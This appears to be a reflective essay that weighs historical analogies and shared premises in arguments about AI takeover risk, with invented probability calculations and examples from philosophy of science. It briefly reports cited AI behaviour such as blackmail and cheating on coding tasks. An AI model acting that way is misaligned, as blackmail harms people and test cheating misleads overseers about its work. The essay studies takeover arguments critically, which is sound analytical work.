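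His catalogue might have been more useful for the instrumental convergence thesis, since some of its precedents don't seem to depend on what individual people want. He writes that the US Department of Homeland Security began as a body to coordinate counterterrorism and quickly accumulated authority over immigration, transport security and disaster response, but Congress gave it most of these responsibilities at the start by merging 22 existing agencies.

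Tumours are a more promising example because human ambition plays no part in their behaviour. They redirect the body's blood supply and evade its immune system, which looks like gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. But tumour cells don't plan. Cells that obtain blood and escape detection leave more copies of themselves, so tumours are evidence about selection, not about what a planning agent with an unfamiliar goal would do.

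A long list can also make a case look stronger than it is. In *Against Doom and Pause AI*, the blogger segyges gives a reading list of arguments against the pessimists, including only those that segyges thinks hardly overlap and would each considerably strengthen the case for doom if wrong. Miller's list would be much shorter by a similar standard, since hardly anyone would worry less about AI after deciding that the milk scandal was irrelevant.

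### Analogies in place of evidence

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of using parables and analogies where they should have used evidence. Barnett also argued with Kokotajlo about smallpox. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers and aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in AI development continuing. They open by acknowledging that their critics think their work will destroy the world. Their commercial interest is a reason to check their claims, and those about the contents of Yudkowsky and Soares's book are easy to check.

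In the chapter that compares training with evolution, they counted roughly 800 words of dialogue between two fictional aliens and more than 1,400 about an imaginary AI company, but found almost no empirical research. They also object that if the theory's predictions are only about future superintelligence, no observation of present systems can count against it.

The complaint about the chapter seems fair, but the proxy premise can be tested, and researchers have done so on existing systems, with mixed results. Yudkowsky and Soares list some real AI behaviour in their online supplement, including blackmail and cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of it is "distinctly human", which they take as evidence against alien drives in AI systems. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of their piece answered that preferences don't have to be alien to be dangerous,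 because a human who became superintelligent might also cause a disaster.

Another commenter defended arguments that don't rest on experiments, on the grounds that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so their absence from weaker ones doesn't refute the argument. The commenter added that laboratory demonstrations of bad behaviour are meant only to show that a danger is plausible. This is a good reply to anyone who demands proof in advance, but pessimists who are highly confident of catastrophe need more evidence than such demonstrations provide.

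Barnett and colleagues also use analogies, some of them no better than the ones they criticize. They argue that people raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will reliably condemn it themselves, so "You do get what you train for." But many medieval merchants grew up in such a culture and found ways to charge interest under other names. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI systems to captive dragons, which would be just as deadly when mature whether they grew up quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether the speed would matter. Yet their own argument just before this relies on another hypothetical case, many generations of genetically enhanced humans.

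The comparison with Microsoft is better because Microsoft is real. Nobody could easily switch it off, but it can't easily take over the world either. It shows that something can be between a harmless tool and an unstoppable conqueror, leaving people time to notice and correct problems. The comparison doesn't show how long AI systems would stay in that range.

### Setting precedents aside

The anonymous essay *But AI is Different* (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that pessimists dismiss historical evidence against their view. For example, people have controlled coerced populations for millennia, so perhaps they could control AI. Pessimists answer that slaves had human goals and limited power, whereas a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. Similarly, neither humans nor chimpanzees strictly optimize for anything, but pessimists say a sufficiently intelligent system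 would find ways to do so.

The essay identifies three ways pessimists can protect their view. They can put superintelligence outside every class of past cases, assume that enough intelligence removes any obstacle, or describe the future system so vaguely that it differs from a precedent in whatever way they need. The essay argues that no observation can then change their minds, so people with the same facts can put the risk at 1 per cent or at 50 per cent.

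This criticism is most damaging to pessimists who also rely on historical cases. If AI is too capable and too alien for the history of slavery to be relevant, the conquest of Mexico should also be irrelevant, since both sides were human and neither was more intelligent. The criticism is weaker against the comparison with apes, which involves a large gap in ability.

However, some claims that AI is different can be checked against evidence. Another of the essay's examples is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI. The writer sees no sign of it in current systems, but METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence that it has at least begun.

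The writer also points out that historians still disagree about what ended slavery despite having extensive archives, so predictions about an unprecedented system should be even less reliable. A commenter who identified itself as Luci, an autonomous AI agent, replied that this applies equally to people who are confident that AI *is* like some past case. Luci is right, and the point counts against confident use of the gorilla analogy as much as the slavery analogy. Another commenter thought that some questions can't be answered without abstract reasoning. Electricity and television never automated all mental work, but their history is a poor guide to AI, which has a much clearer way of doing so.

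Existence proofs largely avoid these problems. They don't have to be independent of the theoretical argument, because one real instance is enough to show that something can happen, whatever else the person citing it believes. The Mamluks, for example, show that soldiers trained from boyhood to be loyal can overthrow the rulers who trained them. Someone who thought this impossible should change their mind. But people who put the risk from AI at 1 per cent and people who put it at 50 per cent already agree that a catastrophe is possible, so an existence proof gives neither group a reason to change its estimate.

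## How much weight a second argument adds

Simple arithmetic helps show how far a historical argument should change someone's estimate of the risk. The numbers in the following example are invented and aren't estimates of the actual risk from AI.

Suppose a theoretical argument for catastrophe has two premises. The first, S, is one that other arguments also need, such as the power premise. Only this argument needs the second. S has a probability of 0.5, the second premise has a probability of 0.6, and the two are statistically independent. The argument is sound if both are true, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

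A second argument needs S and a different private premise, which also has a probability of 0.6. At least one argument is sound if S is true and at least one private premise is true. The probability that both private premises are false is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the probability that at least one argument is sound is 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42.

If the second argument relied on an unrelated premise instead of S, also with a probability of 0.5, the two arguments would share no premises. Each would fail with a probability of 0.7, and both with a probability of 0.49, so the probability that at least one is sound would be 0.51. The second argument adds 0.21 to that probability in this case, but only 0.12 if it shares S.

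The difference arises because when one argument fails, any other argument that shares a premise with it becomes less likely to be sound. If we learn that the first argument is unsound, but not which premise is false, the probability of S drops from 0.5 to 0.29, and the second argument's chance of being sound drops from 0.30 to 0.17.

More generally, let s be the probability of the shared premise S and a the probability of each private premise. If n arguments share S, the chance that at least one is sound is s × [1 − (1 − a)ⁿ]. If they share no premise, and each has its own premise of probability s in place of S, the chance is 1 − (1 − sa)ⁿ. The table gives results for two values of s, with a = 0.6.

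| Number of arguments | Sharing S, s = 0.5 | Sharing nothing, s = 0.5 | Sharing S, s = 0.9 | Sharing nothing, s = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.90 | over 0.99 |

Ten arguments that share premise S can't together provide more support than S allows. A reader who treated them as independent would calculate 0.97 instead of the correct 0.50. Sharing a premise reduces the combined support from two arguments much less when that premise is nearly certain, as in Ngo's nuclear example.

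If a sound argument guarantees the conclusion, these figures are minimums for the conclusion's probability, because it could also be true for reasons nobody has thought of.

A second argument can share so many premises with the first that it adds no independent support. Suppose it needs both S and the first argument's private premise, plus a further premise. It can then be sound only if the first argument is, so the chance that at least one is sound stays at 0.30. The ape comparison is roughly like this when people take their view of what AI will want from the theoretical argument, because it then needs the theory's premises about goals and power as well as a transfer premise. In that case, it can add weight to the case for catastrophe only by making one of the theory's own premises more probable.

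### Evidence for the shared premise

Suppose a historical outcome, such as humans ending up in control of gorillas, had a probability of 0.8 if S is true and 0.4 if S is false. The outcome is then twice as probable if S is true as if S is false, which means its likelihood ratio is 2. To update on the outcome, we multiply the odds of S by this ratio. A probability of 0.5 means odds of 1:1, which become 2:1, or a probability of 0.67. This raises the first argument's chance of being sound from 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 to 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.40.

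The same observation supports every argument that needs S. If there are ten such arguments, it raises the chance that at least one is sound from 0.50 to 0.67. But it isn't evidence about the private premises, so no amount of evidence for S can raise the chance that the first argument is sound above 0.60.

The case is much weaker if something else would probably have produced the same outcome, as migration and greater numbers might have done when modern humans replaced the Neanderthals. Suppose a rival cause makes the observation 0.7 likely even if S is false. The likelihood ratio then falls to 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, which raises the probability of S only to 0.53 and that of the first argument only to 0.32. This holds even without proof that the rival cause was at work, as long as the outcome would have been unsurprising without S.

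Doubts about the transfer premise have the same effect. S is a claim about AI and people, while the observation concerns humans and apes. S might be false even though intelligence gave humans control over apes, because people can do things about AI that apes could never do about humans. Suppose there is an even chance that this is the case if S is false. The observation then has a probability of 0.6 if S is false, halfway between 0.8 and 0.4, and the first argument rises to 0.34 instead of 0.40.

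How a writer found the case matters even more. Suppose the writer looks through ten historical cases, each of which fits S with a probability of 0.8 if S is true and 0.4 if it is false, and then reports one that fits. The writer is almost certain to find at least one such case if S is true, and still has a 0.99 chance of finding one if S is false. That one report should therefore leave the probability of S at roughly 0.50.

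The other nine cases could change the result substantially. The probability that a case doesn't fit is 0.2 if S is true and 0.6 if S is false, so each case that doesn't fit divides the odds of S by three. If five of the ten cases fit and five don't, the probability of S falls to 0.12. A reader who heard only about the five that fit, and thought they were the whole record, would put it at 0.97. Both figures assume that the cases are independent once we know whether S is true, which is doubtful because they all come from the history of a single species.

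### Counting the same case twice

Suppose a reader has already set S at 0.67 because humans dominate other animals, which puts the first argument at 0.40. The reader then finds the gorilla comparison in an essay persuasive and doubles the odds again. This raises S to 0.80 and the argument to 0.48, but the argument should have stayed at 0.40 because the reader has learned nothing new.

This mistake gets worse each time it is repeated. Someone who started at 0.5, read five essays that all mentioned the gorillas, and doubled the odds after each one would end up assigning S a probability of 0.97. Few people do this deliberately, but a comparison that comes up often can easily feel like a large body of evidence. The mistake is also harder to notice when the same history is described differently, for instance as the rapid growth of human capability.

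To avoid counting the case twice, a reader has to estimate how probable S would seem without it, and then take the case into account once. This is difficult to do honestly, because hardly anyone can remember what they thought about intelligence and power before they knew that humans were in charge of the other animals.

Historical cases add less once AI systems have been tested directly. Suppose experiments on these systems have already put S at 0.9, so that the first argument stands at 0.54. A historical case with the same likelihood ratio of 2 raises S to 0.95 and the argument to 0.57. The case is as strong as before, but it adds less because S was already much less uncertain.

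Tests can also lower the probability of a premise. If they had put S at 0.1, the same case would raise the argument's figure from 0.06 to 0.11, a slightly larger step that nearly doubles it. Both calculations keep the likelihood ratio at 2 after the tests. If the tests had instead revealed the mechanism that made the historical case look relevant, knowing the mechanism might screen off the case, as Pope thought understanding culture did for the human jump in ability. The ratio would then be 1, and the case would add nothing.

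### Different methods with the same weakness

Philosophers of science call a result robust if scientists reach it in several independent ways, and they have long disagreed about what counts as independent.

*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt 1981) explains the appeal of robustness with a calculation from engineering. If each step of a derivation fails with probability p, a derivation with m steps succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, which approaches zero as m grows. But if m separate derivations lead to the same result, and each fails with probability p, they all fail with probability pᵐ. Ten unrelated arguments that each fail with probability 0.7 all fail with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 0.97.

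The second formula holds only if the failures are independent. When people wrongly presume that they are, Wimsatt calls the result illusory robustness. His main example is group selection, which is natural selection between groups of organisms. Biologists had built twelve mathematical models of it, and nearly all of them implied that it would rarely matter in nature. Then the biologist Wade bred flour beetles in a laboratory and found that group selection could overwhelm individual selection even when the two worked in opposite directions.

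Wade reexamined the models and found five unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker than it was. Every model included at least three of them, and five models included all five. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so bias against it can't be the whole explanation. Wimsatt thinks they shared a habit of treating groups as mere collections of individuals. Even without bias, writers who compare AI with several historical cases could also share an assumption, for example that whoever won must have been cleverer.

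A longer list of cases would not necessarily help. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, reviewed the debate about scientific models and concluded that a larger number of models does not in itself add support. Using many different modelling frameworks can reduce the risk that they all share the same mistake, but researchers still have to find out whether they do.

*Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of independence between lines of evidence. The first is that they use different materials, techniques or theories. The second is probabilistic: once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning about one line of evidence doesn't change what we expect from the other. Only the second kind allows us to multiply their likelihood ratios.

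Evidence can look varied without being independent. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty argued that DNA was the substance that turned one type of bacterium into another. They had six kinds of evidence, including the substance's chemical composition, its molecular weight and how it reacted to various enzymes. Critics pointed out that every test used samples purified in the same way. The chemical tests of the time could miss a protein content of up to 5 per cent, and a trace of protein might have caused the change. The six tests did share this weakness, although their conclusion about DNA was correct. Similarly, if several arguments about AI share a doubtful premise, they justify less confidence in their conclusion, but it may still be true.

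Stegenga and Menon also show that the support from different lines of evidence may not add up, even when they have no assumptions in common. In their imaginary murder case, half the suspects come from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Of the suspects from La Jolla, 60 per cent are blond and 60 per cent have type A blood. Both figures are 40 per cent for the other suspects. Each clue therefore favours La Jolla with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the ratios would give a probability of 0.69 that the murderer comes from La Jolla.

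But only 20 per cent of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The correct ratio for the two clues together is 0.5, and the probability that the murderer comes from La Jolla is 0.33. The two clues together are therefore evidence against La Jolla, even though each clue alone is evidence for it.

A second historical case might weaken the support that the first one gives, even when both could appear on a list of precedents for AI takeover. Human control over apes fits the view that intelligence brings control, but it also fits the view that accumulated tools and knowledge do. The conquest of Mexico makes the second view more plausible, because the two sides differed in their tools and not in their intelligence. Someone who considers both cases may reasonably have less confidence in the power premise than someone who considers only the apes.

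### Evidence that rules out a rival

The philosopher Schupbach gives a different account of useful variety in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*. He argues that new evidence helps when it rules out an explanation that the earlier evidence left open. Harris (2025) retells his example in *Robustness Reexamined*. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water. Einstein later explained the movement by collisions with molecules, but the grains might also have been moving because of some sexual drive in pollen. Watching more pollen would not have helped decide between these explanations, but researchers could rule out a sexual drive once they saw inorganic particles move in the same way.

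This account explains why Kokotajlo was right to add Afonso to Cortés and Pizarro. Smallpox could also have explained another conquest in the Americas, but Afonso had no help from disease. In the invented example, a rival cause made the observation 0.7 likely without S, which held the first argument at 0.32. If a new case rules out that cause completely, the likelihood falls back to 0.4 and the argument rises back to 0.40. Afonso's victories don't raise it quite that far, because they have rival explanations of their own, such as the Asian land empires' lack of interest in the sea.

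Harris accepts Schupbach's account for experiments like these but doubts that it extends to many cases of agreement among models. If several simulations predict that a treatment will wipe out a disease, the treatment's real-world success explains their agreement only if we also assume that the simulations are accurate enough to show whether it will succeed. Predictions about AI from history face a similar difficulty. What AI systems will do can't explain what happened to the apes or the Aztecs. A general principle about intelligence and power might explain it, but applying that principle to AI requires a transfer premise.

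### When more variety means less support

The variety-of-evidence thesis, in its usual form, is the claim that more varied evidence for a hypothesis confirms it more strongly, other things being equal. Several philosophers have tried to prove this seemingly obvious claim and found exceptions.

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, compared two positive results from one instrument with one positive result from each of two independent instruments. In their model, an instrument is either reliable, with probability r, or produces results at random, in which case a result is positive with probability a. When both results concern the same prediction, the two instruments provide more support only if

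1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r) > 0

If r and a are both 0.5, the left side is 0.5 and two instruments are better. If both are 0.2, the left side is −0.28 and one instrument is better, because an instrument that produces results at random would rarely produce two positive ones. Getting two from the same instrument is therefore a good sign that it works.

In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier found a more troubling exception, involving a different kind of unreliable source that gives the same answer whatever the truth is. In one of their examples, a hypothesis starts at a probability of 0.50, and the source has a 0.75 probability of being reliable. If the source is unreliable, there is a 0.33 chance that it always answers "yes"; otherwise it always answers "no". The hypothesis has two testable consequences, and each has a probability of 0.33 if the hypothesis is true and 0.01 if it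 is false.

Suppose the source reports that the first consequence has occurred. If the hypothesis is true, the probability of this report is 0.75 × 0.33 for a reliable source plus 0.25 × 0.33 for one that says "yes" regardless of the facts, for a total of 0.33. If the hypothesis is false, the probability is 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.33, or 0.09. The report therefore raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.79.

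Asking the same source about the same consequence again leaves the probability of the hypothesis at 0.79, because the source will give the same answer whether it is reliable or stuck. If we instead ask it about the other consequence and it says "yes" again, the probability falls to 0.67.

The probability of the hypothesis falls because, even if the hypothesis is true, each consequence is fairly rare and both occur with a probability of only about 0.11. A source stuck on "yes" better explains two positive reports. The probability that the source is stuck starts at 0.08 and rises to 0.39 after the first report and 0.67 after the second. If the two reports came from fully independent sources, the same model would give the hypothesis a probability of 0.93.

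The invented example above treated every historical observation as a fact, but readers usually learn about history from someone who has interpreted it. A writer who finds evidence that AI is dangerous in the apes, the Neanderthals, the conquests and natural selection is rather like a single source reporting on one consequence after another. Even if AI is dangerous, many historical cases should be ambiguous or point the other way, so an unbroken run of confirmations is some reason to suspect the writer's way of reading history. The same applies to an optimist who finds reassurance in every case. Townsend's account of Mexico is particularly useful because she was writing about the Aztecs and the Spanish and had no forecast about AI to defend.

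It is less clear how often such exceptions occur. Claveau and Grenier allowed variety to come in degrees and found that testing slightly more varied consequences failed to help for about 28 per cent of the combinations of values in their model. Exceptions could be more or less common in practice, since some combinations may occur much more often than others. Claveau and Grenier still recommend the thesis as a rule of thumb.

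In *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* (2020), Landes found inconsistencies in Claveau's measure for partly independent sources. Claveau's counterexamples involving such sources disappear with a simpler measure. The fall from 0.79 to 0.67 involves only one source, so it doesn't depend on the choice of measure. Landes doesn't think he has vindicated the thesis, and other exceptions remain. In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes conclude that we can't judge how much a set of reports confirms a hypothesis without assumptions about how the reports were produced.

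### A second argument as insurance

A second argument may also be worth having in case the first one fails. Staley (2004), in *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims*, distinguishes the strength of evidence from its security, which is how well a claim about the evidence would hold up if one of its assumptions were false. He compares a scientist to an engineer who has more material than a bridge's supports require and can use the surplus to reinforce those supports or build more.

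Physicists at Fermilab did both when they announced evidence for the top quark, a subatomic particle, in 1994. One of their methods, which relied on recognizing another particle called the bottom quark, had picked out six events. To check that method, they applied two others to the same data. If all six events had been errors, they would have expected another method to pick out about one of them, but at least one other method picked out five. This agreement supported the original method because it would have been very unlikely if that method didn't work. The physicists had also confirmed that the methods seldom agreed on events without bottom quarks.

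Historical analogies are rarely checked for whether the same method could have given a different answer. Someone who infers from humans' power over gorillas that intelligence brings control should be able to show that the same way of reading history gives a different answer where it didn't, as with chimpanzees, which are more intelligent than leopards but don't control them. If that reading would credit intelligence whatever the outcome, its agreement with the theory adds no support.

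For their main result, the physicists combined three searches that relied on partly different assumptions. The searches found 2, 7 and 6 candidate events, compared with about 0.6, 3.1 and 2.3 expected from other processes. If an assumption behind only one search had been false, the other two would still have provided some evidence for the top quark, but less than the physicists claimed, because the full strength of the combined result required the assumptions behind all three.

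Staley argues that scientists, like the engineer, have to choose between these two uses, because using the same material for both would count it twice. A reader who has used the ape case to raise the probability of S has already used it as reinforcement, and so can't also count it as additional support.

A second line of support also doesn't help against a weakness it shares with the first. Staley imagines two particle detectors that work on different physical principles but stand behind the same shielding. If stray radiation gets through, both may respond to it, so the second detector doesn't guard against that error. A shared premise is like the shielding. In the invented example, if we discover that the first argument's private premise is false, the second argument still has a 0.30 chance of being sound, whether or not it needs S. If we discover instead that S is false, the second argument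 keeps that chance only if it doesn't need S, and otherwise it adds no support.

How much support a historical case adds therefore depends on which part of the theoretical argument a reader doubts. For someone who suspects that the theorists' reasoning about trained goals is mistaken, natural selection adds a little support, because it produced proxy goals whether or not that reasoning is right. Someone who doubts the power premise would do better with an argument that doesn't need it, such as Bales and colleagues' suggestion that people might hand power to AI systems voluntarily.
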